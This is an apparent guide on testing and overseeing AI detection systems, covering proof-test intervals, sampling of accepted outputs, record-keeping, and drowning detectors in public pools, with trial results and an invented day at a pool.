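Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* treats faults that a short test can find separately from those that only a full test can find. On average, the first kind stays hidden for half the interval between short tests, and the second for half the interval between full tests. Suppose faults again occur once every two years and a short test twice a day can find 70% of them. With these short tests and one full test a year, the school would have a hidden fault about 7.5% of the time. A full test every month without short tests would lower that to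 2.1%, and monthly full tests combined with the short tests would lower it to about 0.65%.

HSE's example concerns a valve that must close in an emergency. With a full test every four years, it would be out of order 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to 1.5%, but even hourly partial tests couldn't get it below 1.4%. HSE made up the failure rates for illustration, but the example explains why a long record of daily checks can give false comfort when every check leaves the same part untested.

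A full test can be hard to arrange. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists parts that nobody can test while the plant is running, or without exposing workers to other dangers. A school has a similar problem, because someone has to carry a replica gun past the cameras. The school would need to run the test when students are away, tell the police dispatcher and the supplier's reviewers beforehand, and mark every alert as a test. The person with the replica should walk through every area the detector is supposed to cover, including the cafeteria, because the test can also reveal places that no camera covers.

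Each test record should list what the test left out. If October's record reads "alert and cancellation tested, cameras 9 to 14 not tested", the person planning November's test can start with those cameras.

### When to change the interval

An operator can use its own test results to decide how often to test. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, proposes rules for doing this with safety equipment on oil and gas installations. A site can consider doubling the interval between tests if it finds hidden faults at less than half the expected rate, and must halve the interval if it finds them at more than twice that rate. In both cases, the site has to be confident that the difference isn't due to chance, which SINTEF checks with a 90% confidence interval.

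In one of SINTEF's examples, a plant has 800 smoke detectors. Its operators expect 11 hidden faults in two years and find only two, so they can consider testing half as often. Staff at a school or pool with a single system would have to wait much longer. If they expected one hidden fault every two years, they would need about 4.6 years without any before they could consider a longer interval under these rules. Three faults in one year would require a shorter interval.

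SINTEF counts only the time since the equipment was last redesigned. Suppliers rarely leave AI software unchanged for 4.6 years, so a single facility may never collect enough evidence to relax its schedule. Five similar facilities with the same software version could collect enough between them in about 11 months. SINTEF also advises against changing an interval on the numbers alone. An operator might reasonably keep monthly tests of a detector that never fails, because the tests also give staff practice.

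### Events that call for an early review

The formula assumes that faults occur at a steady rate, but they are much more likely after some events, such as a software update. If an update breaks the alerts the day after a monthly test, they could stay broken for almost a month.

| Event | What to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Software update or new alert threshold | Full system test, then a larger decision sample | The test before staff rely on the system again, the sample in the first week |
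| Moved camera, building work or a new location | Full system test and decision sample for that area | Before counting the area as covered |
| Incident, near miss or several complaints about one place | Save the logs, then do the first three reviews | Start the same day |
| New staffing pattern, such as late opening or agency staff | Oversight check | In the first week of the new rota |

A supplier may be able to update software remotely, so the contract should require notice of updates. The operator should record the software version with every test. Without that record, nobody can tell whether last month's results apply to the system running today.

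After an incident, staff should save the records before investigating, because automatic deletion continues during the investigation. If reviewers find a danger that could recur that day, managers should switch to the fallback without waiting for the yearly decision.

A new staffing pattern is easy to overlook because the equipment hasn't changed. When a school starts opening its sports hall in the evenings, the detector still works as before, but the trained reviewer may have left at four.

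### What a clean record can prove

A working detector can still miss some events. An operator needs repeated trials to estimate how often it does, and a run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than most people expect.

If a detector misses a share *p* of test events, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent events is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which is close to *e* to the power −*np*. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if a detector catches all *n* test events, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 operations.

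If a school stages one event a week for a year and the detector catches all 52, the school can conclude only that the detector probably misses fewer than about 6% of such events. By the same rule, a pool would need about 300 tests without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 1%. The count should restart after a major software update.

The tests also have to be independent. If the same caretaker carries the same replica past the same camera at seven every Monday morning, the school learns almost nothing about how the system performs in other situations. It should vary the place, the light, the person and the way they hold the object. Errors can also share a cause. The 870 tickets for legally parked cars in New York came largely from one gap in the settings, so they are mostly evidence of a single fault.

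The rule also applies to people. If a review team correctly handles 30 staged errors, it could still be missing one in ten.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of system outputs that staff override. It is cheap to calculate, and managers may be tempted to use it as a measure of oversight. Suppose a system produces 2,000 outputs in a month, of which 100 are wrong, and staff override 100:

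| | Output was wrong | Output was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrode it | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Staff accepted it | 60 | 1,840 | 1,900 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Staff missed 60 of the system's 100 errors and overturned 60 correct outputs, which left 120 wrong results, compared with 100 if nobody had intervened. The oversight looks perfect because the override rate and the system's error rate are both 5%. The staff's work could still be worthwhile if a wrong acceptance did much more harm than a wrong override, but the override rate alone is not enough to determine this.

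An external audit of VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to a European Union briefing. The 5% override rate doesn't show whether officers checked the recommendations or just approved them.

Reviewing only the overrides would make things worse. A manager who looked at the 100 overrides in the example would find that 60 were mistaken and might tell staff to override less. The manager's figures would then improve, but the staff would probably let more errors through.

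The operator therefore has to sample the accepted outputs too. In the example, about 3% of them are wrong (60 of 1,900), so a random sample of 100 would contain about three errors on average and have only a 4% chance of containing none. With a sample of 30, the chance of finding no errors would be 38%. An operator who checks 25 accepted outputs a week would reach 100 in a month.

A sample of this size can reveal a problem but can't measure it well. If three of the 100 sampled outputs were wrong, the number of errors among all 1,900 could be from about 12 to 160. The operator should combine several months of samples before deciding whether staff are improving.

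A rejection rate reveals little about how well reviewers check cases. In AC Transit's first weeks with its new cameras, between 16 June and 25 July 2024, the cameras produced 1,102 cases for review, and these had led to 787 tickets when the agency published its figures. The other 29% of cases had not led to a ticket, though some may still have been waiting for a decision. This suggests that reviewers didn't approve everything, but it doesn't measure how many of the 787 tickets were correct.

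New York's speed cameras had the opposite gap, because the city reviewed only the flagged cases that its contractor, Verra, had not rejected. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) examined 195 of the contractor's rejections. Twelve were wrong, and the contractor lacked the evidence to support another 11. In one case it had mistaken a postal vehicle for an emergency vehicle. Of ten rejections marked "no vehicle present", four showed a vehicle.

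The sample contained 12 errors in 195 rejections, and Verra had rejected more than 400,000 cases in about six weeks. If the sample was representative, roughly 24,000 of those rejections were wrong. The city couldn't have found this by itself, because its contract didn't give it access to the rejected images and Verra deleted them after 45 days. The transport department has since accepted the auditors' recommendation to secure access in its contracts.

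The person who checks a sample of cases should judge each one without knowing whether staff accepted or overrode the AI's decision. They also need information that the first reviewer may not have had. For a bus-lane ticket, that means the street's parking rules and the date fines began, because a checker who sees only the same ten-second video could repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

A purely random sample may contain very few cases from a small group or a new location, so the operator should add some deliberately. The European Union briefing recommends checking more often where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample covers different groups of people. It also points out that sampling does not help people whose cases it leaves out, so they need a way to complain.

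Complaints can also reveal errors, but not every error leads to one. Drivers in Alameda had 14 days from the date on the notice to contest a ticket, and one parent's notice arrived with only seven days left. He went to an office in Oakland to fill in a form, but some drivers in his position would just pay the $110. The operator should therefore investigate when it receives several complaints about one bus stop, but should never take a lack of complaints as proof that the system works.

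### What to record

Six kinds of record cover what an operator needs for all four reviews:

| Record | What it should contain | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Time, camera, software version, recipients, current status | Messages on the recipients' devices |
| Overrides | Who, when, what they changed, a reason from a short list | What turned out to be true |
| Tests | What was tested and left out, result, time to repair | The system's own log |
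| Roster as worked | Who was at each post, with actual start and end times | Logins and access cards |
| Assessed competence | Task, date, assessor, result, expiry date | The roster as worked |
| Follow-up | Problem, responsible manager, deadline, evidence that it is fixed | The next test or sample |

Comparing two records often gives the most useful information. A list of qualified staff and a roster can both look fine separately, but comparing them may show that nobody qualified worked on three Sundays in a row. Baltimore County could not have made this comparison for the Kenwood alert, because it had no attendance logs from its training.

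The follow-up record needs the strictest rule. A problem should stay open until a later test or sample shows that it has gone, and an email reminding staff of the procedure shouldn't be enough to close it. Without this rule, problems can be closed too early, as happened when the Home Office closed the watch-limit recommendation at the border gates.

Operators should also record quiet periods, as long as the system can do this automatically. If the log contains only alerts, a week with no entries could mean that nothing happened or that the detector was off. A signal every few minutes confirming that the camera and software are running would distinguish these cases.

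How long the operator keeps these records depends partly on the law, which sets a six-month minimum for high-risk systems' logs. The operator can keep monthly totals and test results for the yearly decision without keeping every image of visitors.

Sharma writes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that the organisations he assesses often offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. He asks instead for the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should make them intervene, whom they tell and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Sharma is a consultant who has done about a dozen of these assessments, so this is one man's experience. But a manager could easily make a similar request by picking an alert from three months ago and asking who was on duty, what they did and when they last passed a test. If finding the answers takes a week, the records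 won't be much help in an emergency.

### When records become a ritual

Staff may keep filling in a form after they have stopped doing the check it records. This usually starts for understandable reasons. For example, the check takes five minutes, it has found nothing for a year, and people are queuing at the door. A manager will notice a blank box but can't tell an honest "OK" from an invented one, so staff soon learn that inventing an entry is safer than leaving the box blank.

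Some signs of an unreliable record are visible on paper, such as 30 entries in the same pen, checks at exactly 8:00 every day or a test log with no failures. The blank rosters at Luton's gates were at least visibly incomplete, whereas a roster filled in neatly at the end of the week would have been harder to question.

The easiest way to find out whether recorded checks were done is to compare the form with the system's log. If the form lists a test alert on each of the past 30 days and the log contains 19, then 11 tests didn't happen or didn't work. A computer can make this comparison for every entry. The comparison doesn't show whether anyone looked at the test result, so the form could also have a field for something that only a person who did the check would know, such as a four-digit code displayed in the test alert.

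Surprise tests can reveal whether people notice a fault. A manager might disconnect a loudspeaker before opening time to see whether the morning check finds it, with someone standing by to raise an alarm by hand. Threat image projection tests airport screeners in a similar way. The European Union briefing recommends "awareness checkpoints", which are short tasks or simulated anomalies that appear during the work and give the operator data on how attentive its overseers are. These checkpoints suit people at a desk, but a quiz on a lifeguard's smartwatch would distract the lifeguard from watching swimmers.

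A few surprise tests can easily miss a habit of skipping checks. If staff skip one check in three, a single surprise test has a one-in-three chance of catching them, and five tests at random times have an 87% chance. If they skip only one in ten, it would take 29 tests to reach a 95% chance. Log comparisons are better at finding occasional skipping, while surprise tests are better at finding checks that staff carry out without paying attention.

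A manager who finds invented entries should first find out why the check was so hard to do, because punishing one person would teach the others to invent more convincing times. If the whole team skips the check, the form may be too long, or staff may not get the time scheduled for it.

Reviews can also become an empty routine. If a manager signs 12 monthly summaries without asking for a change, the signatures may not reflect any oversight. Once a year, someone from outside could check what changed in the building, the software or the rota in response to ten of the problems the reviews found. If nothing changed, more reviews of the same kind are unlikely to help.

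### Staff time and surveillance

These checks take time that staff could spend with the public. Suppose a facility runs a three-minute test on each of its 14 shifts a week and spends a minute checking each of 50 outputs a week, some accepted and some overridden. Staff also spend 15 seconds on each of 20 overrides a week. Each month, the full test takes two people two hours and the oversight check takes three hours. The total is a little over three hours a week, or just under a tenth of a 35-hour full-time job.

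Most airports and hospitals can manage this. At a small school it may compete with other safety work, and the school could share the sampling with its neighbours or check fewer outputs. It shouldn't save time by asking overseers to do the paperwork while they are watching, because a guard who is typing a reason for the last override is not looking at the next bag.

Operators can also reduce what staff have to record. A field that nobody has used in a year probably only takes up time. The system should fill in times, camera numbers and software versions automatically, so that staff enter only what it can't supply.

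The records also show how individual employees behave, including who overrides most, who works slowly and who left the desk briefly. An operator needs some of this information to show that a trained person was at the post. But if a manager ranks reviewers by response time, they have an incentive to accept every output.

Rankings based on a few tests are mostly noise. Suppose 12 reviewers are equally good, and each recognises 90% of staged errors. If each is tested on ten staged errors, there is a 58% chance that at least one reviewer will score seven or lower by bad luck. A manager who disciplined the lowest scorer each quarter would often punish someone who is as good as their colleagues. A low score should lead to a second test with new cases before it has any consequences, although the person may have to leave the post until then if a missed error could kill someone.

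Records can also protect staff. An overseer accused of ignoring an alert can point to a log showing that the alert never reached their screen, or that they had been at the post for three hours without relief. Staff can defend themselves this way only if they can see and copy the records about themselves. If only managers can open the log, they can cite the overseer's mistakes and omit the lack of relief.

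The operator should agree in advance with staff or their representatives what each record is for and who may read it. The operator can report most results by shift or by post, and name individuals only in competence records and reports of serious incidents. Eye-tracking cameras or keystroke logging would collect far more data than the four reviews need. A staged error gives better evidence of whether an overseer is paying attention, and it takes a few seconds of their time.

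## Drowning detection in public pools: the whole plan applied

Most drowning detectors for public pools use cameras above the water, below it or both. The software detects a solid object lying still on the pool floor, distinguishes it from shadows and reflections, times how long it stays there and alerts the lifeguards. The main international standard, ISO 20380, *Public swimming pools* (2017), covers only this last stage of a drowning and warns that these systems can miss people who float on or just below the surface.

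Newer systems are designed to recognise trouble earlier. According to Hong Kong's Information Services Department, the city's planned system will assess a swimmer's path, position and movement together, and treat someone who keeps sinking as suspicious. ISO's draft standard for such systems, *Public Swimming Pools* (2026), tests them on three behaviours instead of one.

| | ISO 20380 | ISO 20288 (draft) |
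|---|---|---|
| What the system must recognise | A motionless mass on the pool floor | A struggle, sinking without a struggle, or floating face down without moving |
| Time to the alert | At most 15 seconds after the mass comes to rest | About 30 to 45 seconds after the behaviour starts |
| Pass mark | 80% of test positions | 80% overall and 60% for each behaviour |
| False alerts allowed per pool basin | Five a day on average | 15 a day on average |

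The times in the table start from different points. A swimmer may struggle for a while and then sink before the 15 seconds begin, so help can still arrive sooner under the draft's longer limits. The draft also leads to more false alerts. A pool open 14 hours a day could have about one an hour and still comply.

### What ISO 20380 asks of suppliers and operators

Before installing a system, the supplier must study the pool and draw a plan of the areas the cameras will and won't cover. This study becomes part of the contract. The supplier must also test the installed system before it enters service. Every alert must reach staff in at least two ways, one of them by cable. It must include both a sound and a visible signal, and give the swimmer's position to within two metres. The system must warn staff immediately if its performance deteriorates.

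*Drowning Detection Systems* (2021), a study by the research institute of ukactive, a British leisure-industry body, describes the other duties. The supplier must train staff before they first use the system and give them a manual that describes its limits and how to test it. Every day before opening, staff must lower a dummy into the water at a random position and check whether the alarm sounds. Every six months they must repeat the full test across the whole pool. If the system fails, they must take "appropriate actions", which the standard doesn't define.

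A system can pass the test and still have a serious blind spot. The full test of a 25-by-17-metre pool has 54 positions, and the pass mark allows a system to fail at ten of them. Those ten could all be next to each other in the deepest corner, so lifeguards need to see the map of failed positions as well as the overall score.

ISO also defines a false alarm more narrowly than a lifeguard would. The standard counts recognising any motionless object on the floor as a detection, so an alert about a dropped diving brick or a child lying on the bottom for fun is not a false alarm. The limit of five false alarms a day also does not cover activities such as aqua-aerobics. A pool can therefore meet the limit while its lifeguards respond to many more than five alerts a day.

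### Dummies in four pools

In 2019, ukactive tested four suppliers' systems, each in a different 25-metre pool. The standard's test requires an alert within two seconds of the set time, and this happened at only 46% of the positions where the testers placed the dummy. The result is better than it sounds, because many of the failures were early alerts. ukactive's *Drowning Detection System Research Project* (2021) points out that finding a swimmer sooner than expected is a good outcome. The testers also had to judge by eye when the dummy had stopped moving.

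The share of dummies that the systems found within 30 seconds is more informative:

| Dummy | Empty pool | With at least ten swimmers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, torso-shaped | 84% | 82% |
| Lifelike, the size of a child of about eight | 85% | 66% |

With the more realistic dummy and other people in the water, the systems missed about one in three. The standard's compulsory tests would not have revealed this, because staff carry them out in an empty pool. A German guideline that ukactive describes is stricter. It emphasises testing under operating conditions, with a lifelike dummy or a real person, and sets the pass mark at 90%.

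The systems did especially poorly in corners, where they detected the standard dummy in 9 of 16 tests (56%) and the lifelike one in 25 of 64 (39%), although ukactive's text gives around 50% for both. Detection was also worse on slopes.

With swimmers present, the systems found 92% of dummies with dark skin and dark trunks but only 46% of those with light skin and light trunks. ukactive didn't consider colour a significant factor because the light dummy had done best in the empty pool. That is a fair reason for caution, but with 24 tests behind each figure, a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance if the tests were independent. A pool should test both kinds of dummy against its own floor.

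The tests are now seven years old, so suppliers have had time to improve their software. The suppliers also sat on the project's advisory group. ukactive published only combined results, so an operator can't look up the system it is about to buy. Results varied widely between pools, and in the standard test with swimmers, one system found every dummy while another found 46% of them.

ukactive had also planned to analyse the pools' own test records, but dropped the idea because so few existed. Staff at some pools couldn't recall anyone ever doing the full test that they were supposed to repeat every six months.

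### Lifeguards with and without alerts

Well-trained lifeguards can miss a drowning in a quiet pool. The Whanganui Chronicle reports that an inquiry into a death at a council pool in Whanganui, New Zealand, found that the lifeguards were properly trained and few people were in the water. In London in 2016, Anthony Cleon Grant had a cardiac arrest and lay on the bottom for more than five minutes before someone alerted a lifeguard. According to Aquatics International's *Victim’s Family Allows Lifesavers to Review Drowning Footage*, the coroner noted that the lifeguards could have rotated more often, more than one could have been at the poolside, and a detector could have raised the alarm.

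These deaths show why a pool operator might want a detector, but a warning helps only if the lifeguard believes it. *John Rudderham*, an account of a death that a coroner examined in 2001, describes girls who told a lifeguard that their friend was at the bottom of the pool. He replied that they had seen a pipe that blew bubbles, and the pool did have one. The rescue began five minutes after the girls first noticed that John had not come up. A lifeguard who has seen glare cause a dozen alerts has an equally plausible reason to dismiss the next one.

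Evidence on how detectors change lifeguards' attention is thin. ukactive's literature review found little to support or refute the fear that detectors create a false sense of security. Of the 540 lifeguards in its survey who had worked with a detector, 64% said there were too many false alarms, 40% said they could respond faster with the system, and 17% said they concentrated less. The 17% figure is probably too low, because people may not notice or admit that their attention is slipping. Still, 57% preferred working with a detector.

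Screens add another task. British lifeguards often follow the 10:20 rule, which gives them ten seconds to scan their zone and 20 to reach a swimmer in trouble. Some spend half of the ten-second scan looking at screens instead of the water. Others told ukactive that nobody could check eight screens in ten seconds. With alerts on a watch, lifeguards don't have to check screens constantly, but The Conversation notes that a badly placed or badly timed alert can distract them from another incident.

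An operator could measure the effect by having a diver place dummies during normal sessions, with the detector's alerts on for some sessions and off for others. A spare lifeguard would be on guard throughout. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of dummies that lifeguards spot unaided would take about 200 dummies in each condition. A chain of pools could place that many, but a single pool probably couldn't.

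Poseidon, a French supplier, claimed in 2017 that its system had detected and prevented 30 drownings. Eurocom reports a claim by Royal Life Saving Australia, a water-safety organisation, that the technology has helped save at least two people, one in Perth and one in New South Wales. These rescues may well be real, but nobody has independently checked whether the lifeguards would have seen the swimmers anyway. One lifeguard in ukactive's survey said that when an alert was genuine, staff had usually spotted the swimmer already. A pool could check this for its own rescues by recording whether anyone had noticed the swimmer before each alert.

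### Who is installing detectors, and on what terms

About 100 Australian facilities have drowning detectors or are getting them, according to The Nightly's *Inside the lifesaving AI technology that has already saved two Australians*. Local councils are among the buyers. RJ Houston of Royal Life Saving told the outlet that the systems would not replace lifeguards or reduce their numbers. Royal Life Saving Australia is a partner of the supplier Lynxight, so it has an interest in how people see the technology. Its promise on staffing is therefore more useful than its rescue claims, because it gives up an easy selling point, that pools could employ fewer lifeguards.

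The organisation also offers managers and lifeguards a free online course, which Royal Life Saving WA says takes 50 to 60 minutes. Lifeguards would still need to practise with their own pool's detector.

The YMCA of Middle Tennessee began installing AngelEye detectors in May 2026, after a pilot in late 2025, and plans to have them at all 12 of its family centres. Each system goes through up to 30 days of testing before it becomes part of the lifeguards' procedures, Williamson Source reports. The ISO 20380 limit on false alarms is an average over 30 days, so a full-length trial is just long enough to check it. The YMCA says it did not buy the system to replace lifeguards.

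Hong Kong will start with trials in the main pools at Morse Park and Ma On Shan in the first quarter of 2027. The supplier will adjust the camera angles and software to each pool, and front-line staff will advise on daily operations. Winter trials may not show much about how well the system works in a crowded pool in July. This matters because ukactive's systems performed worst when there were swimmers in the water. The city would do well to repeat the tests in summer before it extends the system to more pools.

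The Fala aquapark in Łódź, Poland, is testing a drowning detector after a seven-year-old boy at a holiday day camp spent several minutes under water in July 2026 before anyone noticed. He died in hospital more than two weeks later. Prosecutors have charged two lifeguards and a swimming instructor who was looking after the children. The detector sounds a loud alarm throughout the hall and turns a display red. An aquapark spokesman quoted by Super Express said that the lifeguard is responsible for everything and the system is only an aid.

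Lifeguards are responsible for making the rescue, but they can't repair a camera, hire a colleague or decide how often to test the alarm. If the operator makes them "responsible for everything", including those tasks, it has handed its own duties to the people with the least power to carry them out.

### An extra layer, or fewer lifeguards

All these operators and advocates describe the detector as an addition to lifeguards, but the official texts are less firm. One clause of ISO 20380 says that the systems "are not designed to reduce lifeguard supervision or staffing levels". However, its introduction allows less human monitoring if a robust risk assessment shows that safety won't suffer, and the draft standard repeats this exception. British official guidance takes a similar position, while the German guideline permits detectors only to support supervision.

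The exception is tempting because it saves money. Operators told ukactive that cost was by far the biggest obstacle to buying a detector, and cutting a lifeguard post is the obvious way to recover that cost. Posts can also disappear without a formal decision. One lifeguard in the survey praised the system and added that when it broke down for two weeks, the pool needed more lifeguards on every shift. Its normal rota had evidently come to depend on the detector.

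A simple calculation shows how much attention a pool can afford to lose. Let *L* be the share of drownings that lifeguards miss without a detector, *D* the share that the detector misses, and *L′* the share of those that lifeguards miss too. If staff always respond to a correct alert, the pool with a detector misses *D* × *L′*. It is safer than before only if:

*L′* < *L* / *D*

Suppose lifeguards alone miss 10% of drownings and the detector misses 34%, as ukactive's systems did with the lifelike dummy and swimmers in the water. If the lifeguards stay as attentive as before, and their misses are unrelated to the detector's, 3.4% of drownings go unnoticed. But if the lifeguards relax and miss more than about 29%, the pool is more dangerous than without the detector.

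Skitka's students did much worse than that. They missed 3% of events without an automated aid, and 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce. Lifeguards who reacted the same way to a detector that misses 34% of drownings would miss about 14% of them, compared with 3% before. The detector would help only if it missed fewer than about 7%. The students were working in a flight simulation, and lifeguards watching a pool may resist the effect better. But crowds and glare hide swimmers from both cameras and lifeguards, which makes the result worse.

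Cutting lifeguard posts also removes work that no detector does. Royal Life Saving Australia's *Training in Drowning Detection Systems (DDS)* puts rescues by Australian pool lifeguards at about 7,800 a year. Many of those swimmers presumably never reached the bottom, where an ISO 20380 system would look for them. If the only lifeguard on duty dives in, nobody is watching the other swimmers.

The argument for relying on technology is strongest at pools that have no lifeguard, such as those in some hotels and gyms. At a London gym with no legal duty to provide qualified supervision, Catherine Gibbon had an epileptic seizure in the water and later died. According to Camden New Journal's *Coroner hears of CCTV ‘blind spots' in leisure centre pool deaths*, the inquest found that staff had not watched the monitors adequately and that she had floated into a blind spot left by a broken camera. The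 CCTV had no automatic alarm. A drowning detector might have alerted staff who were not watching the monitors, but it would not have made up for the broken camera, and someone able to make a rescue would still have had to be nearby.

### One day at an invented pool

The pool in this example is 25 metres by 17 and is open from 7:00 to 21:00. Its detector has eight underwater cameras and sounds the alarm when someone has lain still on the bottom for ten seconds. The written plan requires two lifeguards at the poolside and a third to relieve them, so that nobody watches for more than 30 minutes at a time. All three must have passed a practical test on the detector. Marta is the duty manager until 14:00, when Owen takes over.

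At 6:30, Marta starts the opening test by picking a part of the pool that nobody has tested this week, and Joel, a lifeguard, lowers the dummy there. The siren sounds after 11 seconds and the display shows the right place. Joel's watch vibrates, but his colleague Aisha's doesn't because its battery is flat. Marta decides the pool can't open yet, gives Aisha another watch and has Joel repeat the test, which works. She writes down the position, the delay, which devices received each alert and the flat battery.

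If each camera covers a different eighth of the pool, a dummy placed at a random spot has a one-in-eight chance of revealing a dead camera. Marta tests one area a day in random order, without repeating any, so she would find the dead camera within eight days.

**10:10, a false alert.** The siren sounds and the display shows a spot near the windows, in Aisha's zone. Glare hides the pool floor, so she walks along the edge until she can see it, and finds only tiles. Joel watches both zones until she has cancelled the alert and chosen "nothing there, glare" from a list. The system adds the time and the picture.

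This is the third such alert from that spot this week, so Marta has to decide what to do. ISO 20380 requires systems to let trained staff switch off detection in part of the pool for a period they choose, which is useful for rescue drills. Switching it off here would stop the glare alerts, but also any real alert from the same place. The pool's plan therefore reserves this control for the duty manager and forbids its use where people are swimming. Marta lowers the blinds and records the fault for the pool's general manager, who can pay for a film on the window.

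At 11:25, a woman stops swimming at the deep end and sinks without a sound. Joel is responsible for that zone, but he is telling two boys not to run. Ten seconds after she comes to rest, the siren sounds. Joel looks at the water before the display, sees a shape on the floor, blows his whistle and dives in. He doesn't need anyone's agreement. Aisha orders everyone else out of the pool, relief lifeguard Tom brings the first-aid equipment, and Marta calls an ambulance. The woman is breathing when it arrives.

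Marta saves the footage and the alarm log straight away, since the standard requires the system to keep the log for only 30 days. Joel and Aisha write down what they remember before they watch the video. Marta also records that nobody had seen the woman before the siren. Joel and Aisha are shaken and only Tom is fit to watch the water, so Marta keeps the pool closed until the afternoon lifeguards arrive at 13:00.

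At 13:40 the display shows that camera 6 has a blurred picture and no longer covers one corner of the deep end. The supplier can't send anyone until the next day. Marta closes the lane along that wall, because stationing the relief lifeguard at the corner would mean nobody could take breaks. She tells each lifeguard why the lane is closed and writes down the time, the camera and the closed area. Owen reads and signs the entry when he takes over. The lane will reopen only after the detector has found a dummy in that corner.

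At 14:20, a lifeguard due at 17:00 phones in sick, leaving two trained people for the evening. Owen calls the reserve, who can't come before 18:30. Leo, a qualified lifeguard, is free at 17:00 but hasn't taken the detector test. Owen could explain the closed lane to him in a minute, but Leo has never cancelled an alert or responded to one, so Owen doesn't count him as cover. Until the reserve arrives, everyone leaves the water for ten minutes after each half hour of swimming so that both lifeguards can rest. Swimmers complain, and Owen records who stood at each post, when the breaks began and ended, and why he introduced them.

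**21:00, the closing record.** Owen compares the system's log with what staff have written. The log contains nine alerts: two opening tests, one rescue and six false alerts. Staff gave a reason for five of the false alerts. Somebody cancelled the other after two seconds, at 19:52, without giving a reason. The lifeguard may already have been looking at that swimmer, or may have pressed the button out of habit. The log doesn't show which, so Owen makes a note to ask the next day. He leaves three problems open for the general manager, who reads the record each morning: the glare, camera 6 and the lack of an evening reserve.

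On most days nobody sinks, so a pool could lack any part of this plan for years without noticing. On this particular day, each gap would have mattered at a different moment:

| Missing element | What could have happened |
|---|---|
| Power to cancel | The 10:10 siren keeps sounding, and nobody can tell when the next alert begins |
| Training | At 11:25 Joel assumes it is glare again and finishes talking to the boys |
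| Trained cover | Leo fills the post at 17:00 and has to work out what the siren means during an emergency |
| Fallback | Marta has no agreed way to run the pool without camera 6, so she leaves the corner open |
| Periodic review | The glare alerts continue all winter, and lifeguards learn to expect bare tiles |
| Recorded checks | Owen never hears about camera 6 and reopens the lane for the evening rush |

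The situation in the first row has happened at a real pool. One lifeguard told ukactive that the system often froze and set off the evacuation alarm no matter how many times staff pressed the cancel button.
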